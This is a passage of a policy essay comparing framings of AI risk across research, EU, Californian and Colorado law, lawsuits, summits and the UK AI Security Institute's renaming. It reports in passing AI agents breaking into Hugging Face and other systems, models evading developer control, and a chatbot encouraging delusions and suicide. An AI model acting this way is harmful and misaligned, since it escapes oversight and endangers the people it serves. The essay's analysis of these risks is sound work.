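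The results are also more compatible with cultural cognition than Koçak and colleagues suggest. They say that theories based on worldviews would not predict so few disputes about values, but in Kahan's climate study, people with different values disagreed about whether climate change was dangerous and argued about it as a matter of fact. Koçak and colleagues study where arguments diverge, not why each speaker came to believe the premises. One of their findings may bear on the second question, because industry speakers were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. Industry speakers may know more about the technology, or they may find it easier to believe in because they build it.

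One podcast is also a narrow sample. Lex Fridman mostly chose guests to discuss science and technology, and they may argue about mechanisms because he asks about them. A fraud victim or a data worker might have talked more about justice.

### Two months of arguing

Koçak and colleagues cite in support the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute ran the project in April and May 2023, after a 2022 tournament had found large disagreements between experts in relevant fields and generalist forecasters. It brought together 22 people, drawn from both groups, who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

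Participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds, and neither group moved far towards the other. The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, lasting damage to human numbers or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics thought disaster possible but mostly doubted that it would come soon, which is a disagreement about forecasts.

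This check is partly independent of the podcast study, since it involved different people who could question each other. But it shares a weakness with that study, because it again divided people by whether they feared extinction. The organisers also asked for probabilities, which encourages people to argue about them. Both choices made the study unlikely to uncover a moral conflict.

A disagreement about forecasts can be as stubborn as one about values. A forecast for 2100 depends on broad assumptions, such as how quickly technologies spread and how often confident predictions of disaster come true, and two months of discussion is unlikely to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They also explain why they find little middle ground between their view and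 AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

Koçak and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasts, which people can revise as evidence arrives. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton have both revised theirs, in opposite directions. But Koçak and colleagues also warn that disputes about forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which may already be happening if Transformer is right about the left.

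### Harms that add up

Some writers reject the choice between extinction and present harms. Bristow and colleagues argue that views on AI aren't binary. Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

Most warnings describe what Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, calls a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On that picture, present harms are a separate subject. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's alternative is an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. The comparison is with climate change, where no single emission does much damage but the total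 does. Kasirzadeh borrows the steps from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect each other:

1. Something fairly small goes wrong, such as a fault in one AI system.
2. The effects spread to whatever depends on it. Other systems may use its output, for example, and repeat its errors.
3. Feedback makes the damage worse. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democracy.
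4. The whole becomes so fragile that a modest shock, which it would once have survived, causes a sudden collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. A government that nobody trusts will struggle to manage mass unemployment, and unemployed people have more reason to believe propaganda against it.

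If this is right, some of the argument over priorities disappears. Policy A would also slightly lower the risk of collapse by preserving trust in the state, so it would serve the same goal as Policy B to some extent. People with different values could then support the same policy. Whether they should depends on whether preserving trust does lower that risk, and Koçak and colleagues found that people disagreed most about causal claims of this kind.

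The weakest part of the claim is the word "unrecoverable". The Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government, and the country then held an election and formed another one. Countries have also recovered from plagues, world wars and mass unemployment. Kasirzadeh would answer that AI could damage many institutions in many countries at once, which is plausible, but the paper does not try to estimate where the critical thresholds lie. Without an estimate, anyone could present almost any harm as a step towards extinction, and nobody could show that it wasn't. Accumulation also gives people time to notice and repair the damage, and MIRI thinks a superintelligence would not give them that time. Someone who shares MIRI's forecast would welcome a better benefits system and still not feel much safer.

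The accumulative view also makes present harms seem important because of where they might lead, but the Jansens were owed their allowance whether or not losing it weakened the Dutch state.

### Technology and its bottlenecks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides the debate differently, placing people on a chart with two axes. One axis is how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as laws, professional habits and slow-moving organisations, that limit what its abilities achieve. The essay also announces the three researchers' new non-profit, STABL. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and not something like a separate species.

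Many AI executives take AI's power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks that slow its effects, as when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI's improvement as the main way to stay safe. Other people see the bottlenecks but want to keep existing institutions as they are and make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Executives tend to overlook the trials, and defenders of existing institutions tend to stop after pointing them out. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They also want society to prepare for AI systems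 that go wrong, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available however well developers train them.

The chart is useful because both axes are predictions, so it can separate people whom labels such as "safety" and "ethics" lump together. Its treatment of the industry's critics is less convincing. Bottlenecks slow down benefits that people have to adopt, such as a new drug, but a hostile system doesn't need anyone to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need the company to change its procedures. DAIR also fits poorly in the other group. It opposes much of what the AI companies are doing but does not want to preserve existing institutions, because it thinks many of them are already unjust.

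Critics from opposite directions dislike the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes. It also suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is correct. Watters (2026) objects in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, and treats the choice of the word as rhetoric.

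Kapoor and colleagues also make a value judgement that neither axis covers. They regard resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as an example of people standing in the way of progress. A taxi driver could agree that the cars are safer and that only the law keeps them off the road, and still want to keep the law because she needs the work.

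## How framings enter laws and summits

Lawmakers who regulate AI have to specify whom they want to protect and how much damage matters, details that people debating AI can leave vague for years. The EU, California and Colorado have all done so, and their laws protect different people.

### The EU's four tiers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". The Act doesn't require anyone to multiply the two, though the definition resembles the formula for ranking policies. Lawmakers sorted AI systems in advance, mostly by use, into the four tiers that *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes.

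| Tier | Examples | Rule | Who it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, scraping faces from the internet, reading emotions at work or school | Ban, with some exceptions | People whom others want to manipulate, score or watch |
| High | Software for hiring, credit checks, policing, migration and benefits | Tight controls, including human oversight | People who need a decision from someone with power over them |
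| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure | People who might be fooled |
| Minimal | Spam filters, most games | Almost none | Nobody in particular |

Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, the German regulator's guide, says that the vast majority of AI applications pose no particular risk.

The Act's definition of risk does not fit its purpose well. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that probability and severity imply numbers, while the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a different kind of judgement. It is hard to say how severe it is to lose a fair hearing, or to compare that loss with a broken leg. The tiers mostly avoid the problem. A program that decides who qualifies for public benefits is normally high-risk even if it is very accurate, because the list of high-risk uses includes granting, cutting and reclaiming benefits.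 That list would almost certainly have covered the Dutch fraud score.

### A separate category for powerful models

The Act treats the most capable models differently. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal had only the risk levels. The Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on models during the negotiations.

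That chapter introduces "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely as other companies build on those models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. This part of the Act protects the public at large, including people who have never used the model or been subject to a decision made with it.

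A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how to comply. It names four systemic risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Developers who sign the final code must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They may therefore still have to address discrimination, but they have more freedom to decide that it doesn't apply. The Act's definition would have allowed either list, so the choice that most affected whose concerns counted came in a supporting document that few voters will have heard of.

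The shorter list has a reasonable defence. The Act already deals with discrimination through the high-risk tier, where a regulator can examine a particular hiring program used on particular applicants. The defence is weaker when a manager asks an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs, because the chatbot's developer may never have intended it for hiring. The defence also depends on the high-risk rules, which are not in force.

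### What the EU delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act for the first time. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, which were due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices has until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on schedule.

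For some people, the delay is longer than it looks. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if someone later changes its design significantly. A company can therefore keep using an old hiring program indefinitely without complying. Public authorities can't, though the original Act gave them until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

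The EU postponed protection for people refused a job or a loan, and kept the rules against weapons and loss of control. This is roughly what the distraction claim predicts, but the reasons officials gave had nothing to do with extinction. Legal 500 reports that they blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, whereas the code for model developers was ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that the language around the amendments was about "simplification" and protecting Europe's competitiveness, which belongs to the growth-and-rivalry framing. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the EU only gave itself more time instead of fixing the Act.

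The amendments also added protection against a present harm. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the ban came from the Parliament and was not in the Commission's original text. It also reports that the EU widened the right to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. Both changes suggest that officials were not trying to bury present harms. The ban was probably easier to agree on than rules that thousands of employers would have to follow, because its victims are obvious and few legitimate companies would oppose it.

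### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts, and then signed this one. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

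1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

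The definition counts an incident that kills 51 people as a catastrophe, but not one that kills 50. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, however many people that activity might kill. SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own thresholds and must say what it will do about a danger and then do it, but the law doesn't require it to make the danger small.

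The law was written for the existential-risk framing, but it may not have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the incidents that worried its supporters most. The break-in resembles two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, but there were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require bodily injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute that the break-in met nearly any of those conditions.

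California's legislators seem to have expected some of these problems. They noted that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told the state's technology department to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 2027. Other states have copied the approach. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that will require independent audits from 2028.

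### Colorado's two laws

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) focused on discrimination. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age, sex or disability. The law covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and essential government services. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the organisations using the systems also had to assess each system's impact every year.

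That law never took effect. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, now calls it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new law avoids the term "artificial intelligence" altogether and refers to "automated decision-making technology". Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the provisions it dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the annual assessment.

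Most of the remaining rules apply once something has gone wrong for a particular person. Organisations must tell people that they use such technology. If it materially influences a decision against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain its role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Individuals cannot sue under it, though older laws against discrimination still apply. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

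In Kaminski's terms, Colorado replaced a law about risk with one closer to a law about harm. The first version would have required organisations to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The second, like the first, gives individuals some recourse against a bad decision, but it relies on someone happening to notice a pattern of discrimination. A rejected applicant can learn that a program scored her without knowing that it rejects most women.

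The new law's start is also uncertain. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported on 27 November that the state had adopted the detailed rules, and that the AI company xAI had 28 days from their adoption to ask a federal court to block the law. If xAI does, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the request.

### Two cases of equal size

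Suppose a government computer wrongly refuses benefits to 10,000 people. If each refusal is a twentieth as bad as a death, as in the earlier example, the total loss is equivalent to 500 lives. Now suppose a new frontier model creates a one in 2,000 chance that terrorists will kill a million people in a biological attack. The expected loss is also 500 lives. Someone who ranked policies only by expected loss would give the two equal weight, but the laws do not.

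| Law | 10,000 wrongful refusals | Small chance of a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered as high-risk, but only from December 2027 and later for many existing systems | Covered now as a systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Colorado 2024 (repealed) | Covered, with its main duties aimed at discrimination | Not covered |
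| Colorado 2026 | Probably covered, unless the program counts as fraud prevention | Not covered |

Under California's law, a thousand times as many families could lose their benefits without anyone having to report a critical safety incident. Even if a lost allowance counts as lost property, 10,000 people would each have to lose more than $100,000 for the total to exceed $1 billion, and the tax authority never asked the Jansens for more than €9,000 at a time. The refusals would also have to count as a single incident in which a frontier model did one of the three things the law lists.

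The attack might not qualify either. SB 53 excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is also a foundation model. The law also sets no numerical threshold for "material", so a company could argue that a one in 2,000 risk is too small to count. That would be a strange argument to make about a million deaths, but the definition allows it.

Colorado's 2024 law exempted most anti-fraud technology, but not when the technology was a substantial factor in an important decision. The 2026 law says that a covered decision does not include activities relating to technology used for fraud prevention, and it has no such exception. An agency could easily describe the Dutch program as fraud prevention. A court might read the exemption narrowly, because it also mentions controls that state or federal law requires. Otherwise, the family's right to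 an explanation would depend on whether the agency had framed the problem as false claims or as false accusations.

It is also unclear whether the new law covers government agencies. It applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which clearly includes a private contractor that runs a benefits system. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but it doesn't specify whether a state agency counts as doing business.

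As with the definition of frontier AI, these gaps matter less if another law fills them. For example, a Californian who is refused a benefit can appeal under ordinary welfare law.

### Two kinds of lawsuit

The same disagreement has reached the courts in another form. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

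Four weeks later, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

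The attorneys general have the easier case to explain. They can point to users who were hurt and compare what OpenAI said about its product with what the product did. They still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the injuries, which is difficult when someone was already ill or in despair. If they win, OpenAI might pay penalties and change how ChatGPT treats teenagers, but could keep building more powerful models.

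The nonprofits are asking a judge to act on a harm that has not happened. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which ruled out damages for a mere risk of future harm, binds federal courts, but California also limits who can sue. Private parties can use its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's highest court accepted that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it objects to. The nonprofits' case about human survival may therefore depend on whether a campaign group can show that its staff spent time on the problem.

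The nonprofits' clever use of the executives' warnings is awkward for the companies. A defendant could reply that the danger is too speculative for a court, but its chief executive may have signed a statement comparing the danger to nuclear war. If such warnings are a strategy, as Kayser-Bril thinks, this is one way it could backfire. A judge may still leave a ban on the most advanced AI to elected legislators. Most of the attorneys general are elected, so voters who disagree with them can remove them, but voters have no such power over Public Citizen.

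### Who helped to write the state laws

After his veto, Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes California's law as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into effect. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Support extended beyond people who fear extinction. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union among the supporters, along with several groups concerned that AI could go rogue. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none.

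Colorado's legislators told the attorney general to consult consumer advocates as well as companies, and business took full advantage. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, which says it represents more than three million businesses. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations got used to the law. Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations and for a published estimate of compliance costs. These are fair requests from someone who has to comply. A person who will be refused a flat in March 2027 has an equally strong interest in the timetable, but probably doesn't know it yet and has no trade association to argue for them.

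### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four international summits on AI have taken place since 2023, and their official themes have steadily moved away from catastrophe.

| Summit | Declared themes | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 (AI Safety Summit) | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it | Invited governments, companies and researchers; 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration |
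| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A smaller group of governments, with leaders meeting online; 16 companies made safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 (AI Action Summit) | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries |
| New Delhi, February 2026 (AI Impact Summit) | "People, planet and progress" | Governments and companies, with a large exhibition alongside |

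Just before the Bletchley meeting, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The organisers included the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was preoccupied with speculative dangers and had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their examples of present harm included being fired by an algorithm and being unfairly profiled when applying for a loan.

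They were right about workers but less right about the present-harm side in general. The British government's list of invited organisations included the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. It did not include the unions that signed the letter. So the hosts invited researchers and campaigners who speak about people harmed by AI, but not the organisations those people can join and vote in. The declaration mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but it kept its strongest language, about "serious, even catastrophic, harm", for frontier models.

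The later agendas addressed the letter's main complaint, and Paris had a whole theme on the future of work. But if talk of extinction had been keeping workers' concerns off the agenda, workers should have gained most when that talk receded, and the gains seem to have gone largely to business. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in French AI. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The US and Britain then declined to sign the final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. A longer guest list also gives each guest less influence. A union leader among a thousand people in Paris could say more about work than one who was not invited to Bletchley, but no government had to act on it.

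### What African governments emphasise

Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley declaration. Many other governments on the continent have published AI strategies, which partly show what they would have put on the agenda. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the full text of strategies from thirteen countries and the African Union, and of 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated how much each document emphasised development and safety.

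All fourteen strategies scored high on development. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, six others scored between medium and medium-high, and six scored low, including Egypt and Senegal. The dangers governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about concentrated power or increasingly capable frontier models.

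The ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether two people rated the documents independently, or how often they agreed. Ethiopia scored medium-high on safety in its strategy and low in its speeches, a difference that may reflect the occasion more than the policy. The corpus also leaves out some documents because of language.

A bigger problem is how the study sorts the dangers. It separates "proximate" safety, which covers near-term problems with existing systems, from "structural" safety, which includes concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and AI that pursues the wrong goals. It reports that structural concerns are largely absent, but it also mentions that Kenya's strategy identifies "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as challenges. Both are about concentrated power and dependence on foreign companies. The study may have missed a structural concern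 because the Kenyan government expressed it in its own vocabulary instead of that of AI safety, which would be the same mistake critics accuse the Bletchley organisers of making.

Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to pay more attention to safety, and call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial". They consider the objection that a government short of clinics and electricity is right to put safety later, and reply that disinformation and surveillance are already happening in Africa. This is a good answer for those problems but a weaker one for loss of control, because a government with no frontier laboratory has little it can regulate at home. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, used the growth framing when he said "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", and Ethiopia has more reason than most countries to adopt it.

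Their argument about representation doesn't depend on the ratings. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to places with different languages and infrastructure. Even a government that cares mainly about growth would want a say in those tests if foreign companies and regulators will use them to decide which systems its citizens can have. The strategies also reflect only what governments say, and the Kenyan workers who filtered text for OpenAI might rank the dangers quite differently from the ministers in Nairobi who want the industry to grow.

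## Reading a policy text for its ideology

A broad survey of policy documents can miss a concern that officials put in their own words, as when Kenya's government wrote about "data colonialism". Close reading is meant to catch such concerns. The analyst reads a short text slowly and works out what its writers took for granted. The method suits announcements too short for quantitative analysis, but it is easy to do badly, because an analyst who expects to find an ideology usually will.

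### Working backwards from the remedy

The best-known procedure for policy texts is "What's the Problem Represented to be?", or WPR, which Carol Bacchi of the University of Adelaide introduced in 1999. Rönnblom and Edwards (2025), in *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi’s WPR approach*, put its citations at around 19,000, half of them since 2020.

The method rests on one premise, which Bacchi (2012) explains in *Introducing the ‘What's the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*. What people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. If a government offers women training courses so that they can win promotion, it implies that a lack of training is holding them back, whatever it may write elsewhere about employers. Entman treats the remedy as one part of a frame among four. Bacchi starts from it and works back to the problem. In shortened form, the analyst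 asks:

1. What problem does the proposal imply?
2. What does this version of the problem take for granted?
3. How did people come to see the problem this way?
4. What does it leave out, and could someone describe the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have?
6. Who produced, spread and defended it, and how have others challenged it, or how could they?

The analyst then puts the same questions to his or her own proposals. Bacchi (2021), in *Introducing WPR*, notes that most people who use the method skip this step.

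Another common mistake is to copy out the problems that officials name. Rönnblom and Edwards often see it in students' work and in articles they review. In their example, gender equality policy, officials may mention men's privilege, but if nearly all their measures are about "fixing the women", the policy implies that women are the problem.

Bacchi also holds that there are no problems as such, only representations of them, a theory that many users of the questions ignore. *Governing AI Applying WPR* (Bacchi, 2025) quotes the sociologist Mitchell Dean's remark that "There is no such thing as risk in reality". Dean means, sensibly enough, that risk is a way of ordering events so that someone can manage them. But much of the AI debate is about whether the events will happen, and the theory doesn't help answer that. Rönnblom and Edwards worry that people who drop the theory end up following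 the questions like a recipe. For reading a press release, though, the questions work well even used that way, if you assume that problems exist and that officials describe them selectively.

### A new name, announced in Munich

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced the change in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help assess frontier AI. The government also announced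 an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services. The sentence that attracted the most attention said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The measures on weapons and crime imply that the problem is malicious people using AI. Kyle nearly said so when he mentioned "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". In the press release, the government also hoped to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake", which implies, though nobody says so, that people are too wary of AI and that the economy uses too little of it. A reader looking only for dangers would miss this second problem, although the title mentions growth.

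Several assumptions connect these two problems. Ministers assumed that harm mostly comes from misuse, so an organisation that uses its software as intended, as the Dutch tax authority did, is not an obvious concern. They also assumed that security produces confidence, confidence produces uptake, and uptake produces growth that puts "more money in people's pockets". Any of these steps could fail, and the people in DAIR's list would probably dispute the last. Ministers wrote of "the most serious risks" as if bias obviously didn't qualify. Pairing bias with freedom of speech may make discrimination look like another political quarrel, though an official may simply have been listing two topics that belonged elsewhere. The people ministers promised to protect were "citizens", which, taken literally, excludes foreign residents.

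The narrowing began before Kyle took office. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) recounts that the government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics in September 2023 without announcing it. Ian Hogarth, who led the Frontier AI Taskforce that year and chaired the institute in 2025, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". If so, the new name reflected an existing priority. Kyle spoke days after the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance had dismissed AI safety as a topic, so the government may have wanted to please Washington. But the press release contains no evidence for that beyond its timing, and Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the Americans did.

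The press release leaves out workers, privacy and loss of control, but the government had not stopped worrying about loss of control. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the warning in the first *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves". He also explained that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination. This answers the charge that the government had abandoned bias, but not a narrower complaint, because Kyle did not write that anyone would test the most advanced models for it.

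The press release also presents Anthropic as a partner without saying what the institute could do if a company refused it access, an omission that only became obvious later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. There were also reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was testing the latest models in October, under voluntary agreements.

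Bacchi divides effects into three kinds. The first concerns what people can easily say. Someone who thinks biased models are dangerous now has to explain why that is a matter of security, whereas "safety" could include it. The second concerns the roles a text gives people. Here the public appear as possible victims of crime and as hesitant customers, and hardly at all as people who might refuse AI or complain about it. The third concerns what happens in people's lives, which can't be learned by rereading the text.

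The institute's later work is a better guide. The AI Security Institute's website describes research on the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI, and features a large study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*. Persuasion doesn't fit neatly among weapons, fraud and hacking. Oldenburg and Papyshev, citing the institute's 2025 research agenda, even list bias among its topics. Kyle had promised that the institute's work "won't change", which anyone could test by comparing its publications from before and after the speech.

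The press release quotes Kyle, Hogarth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and nobody who might object. Objections soon followed. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. Both this headline and that of McKeon (2025), *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, use the word "drop", which assumes that the institute had focused on these topics. Officials had written only that it "will not focus" on them. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), critics of the defence partnership shrewdly used the government's own term, "security", against its policy, arguing that frontier models themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

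The government has since changed how it describes the problem. In October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems, ministers promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who called dependence on foreign technology "a question of democratic power". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no timetable.

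The last step, which most people skip, is to examine their own assumptions. A reader who finds the sentence about bias the most telling one in the press release probably already thinks that discrimination by AI is a serious danger. Someone from MIRI would first notice that loss of control is missing, and Andreessen might ask why taxpayers should fund the institute at all. The first two omissions are real, but readers can't tell from the text which of them needs explaining.

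### Two organisations, two stories

In a paper published in July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Ferri and Gloerich used narrative theory, the study of how stories are put together, to compare the Future of Life Institute with DAIR. They used two "conceptual lenses", existential risk and ongoing harm, to compare the organisations' positions on which risks come first, how to regulate AI and who is responsible. They concluded that the Future of Life Institute takes a longtermist view and puts preventing existential risk first, while DAIR gives priority to ongoing harm and violations of human rights.

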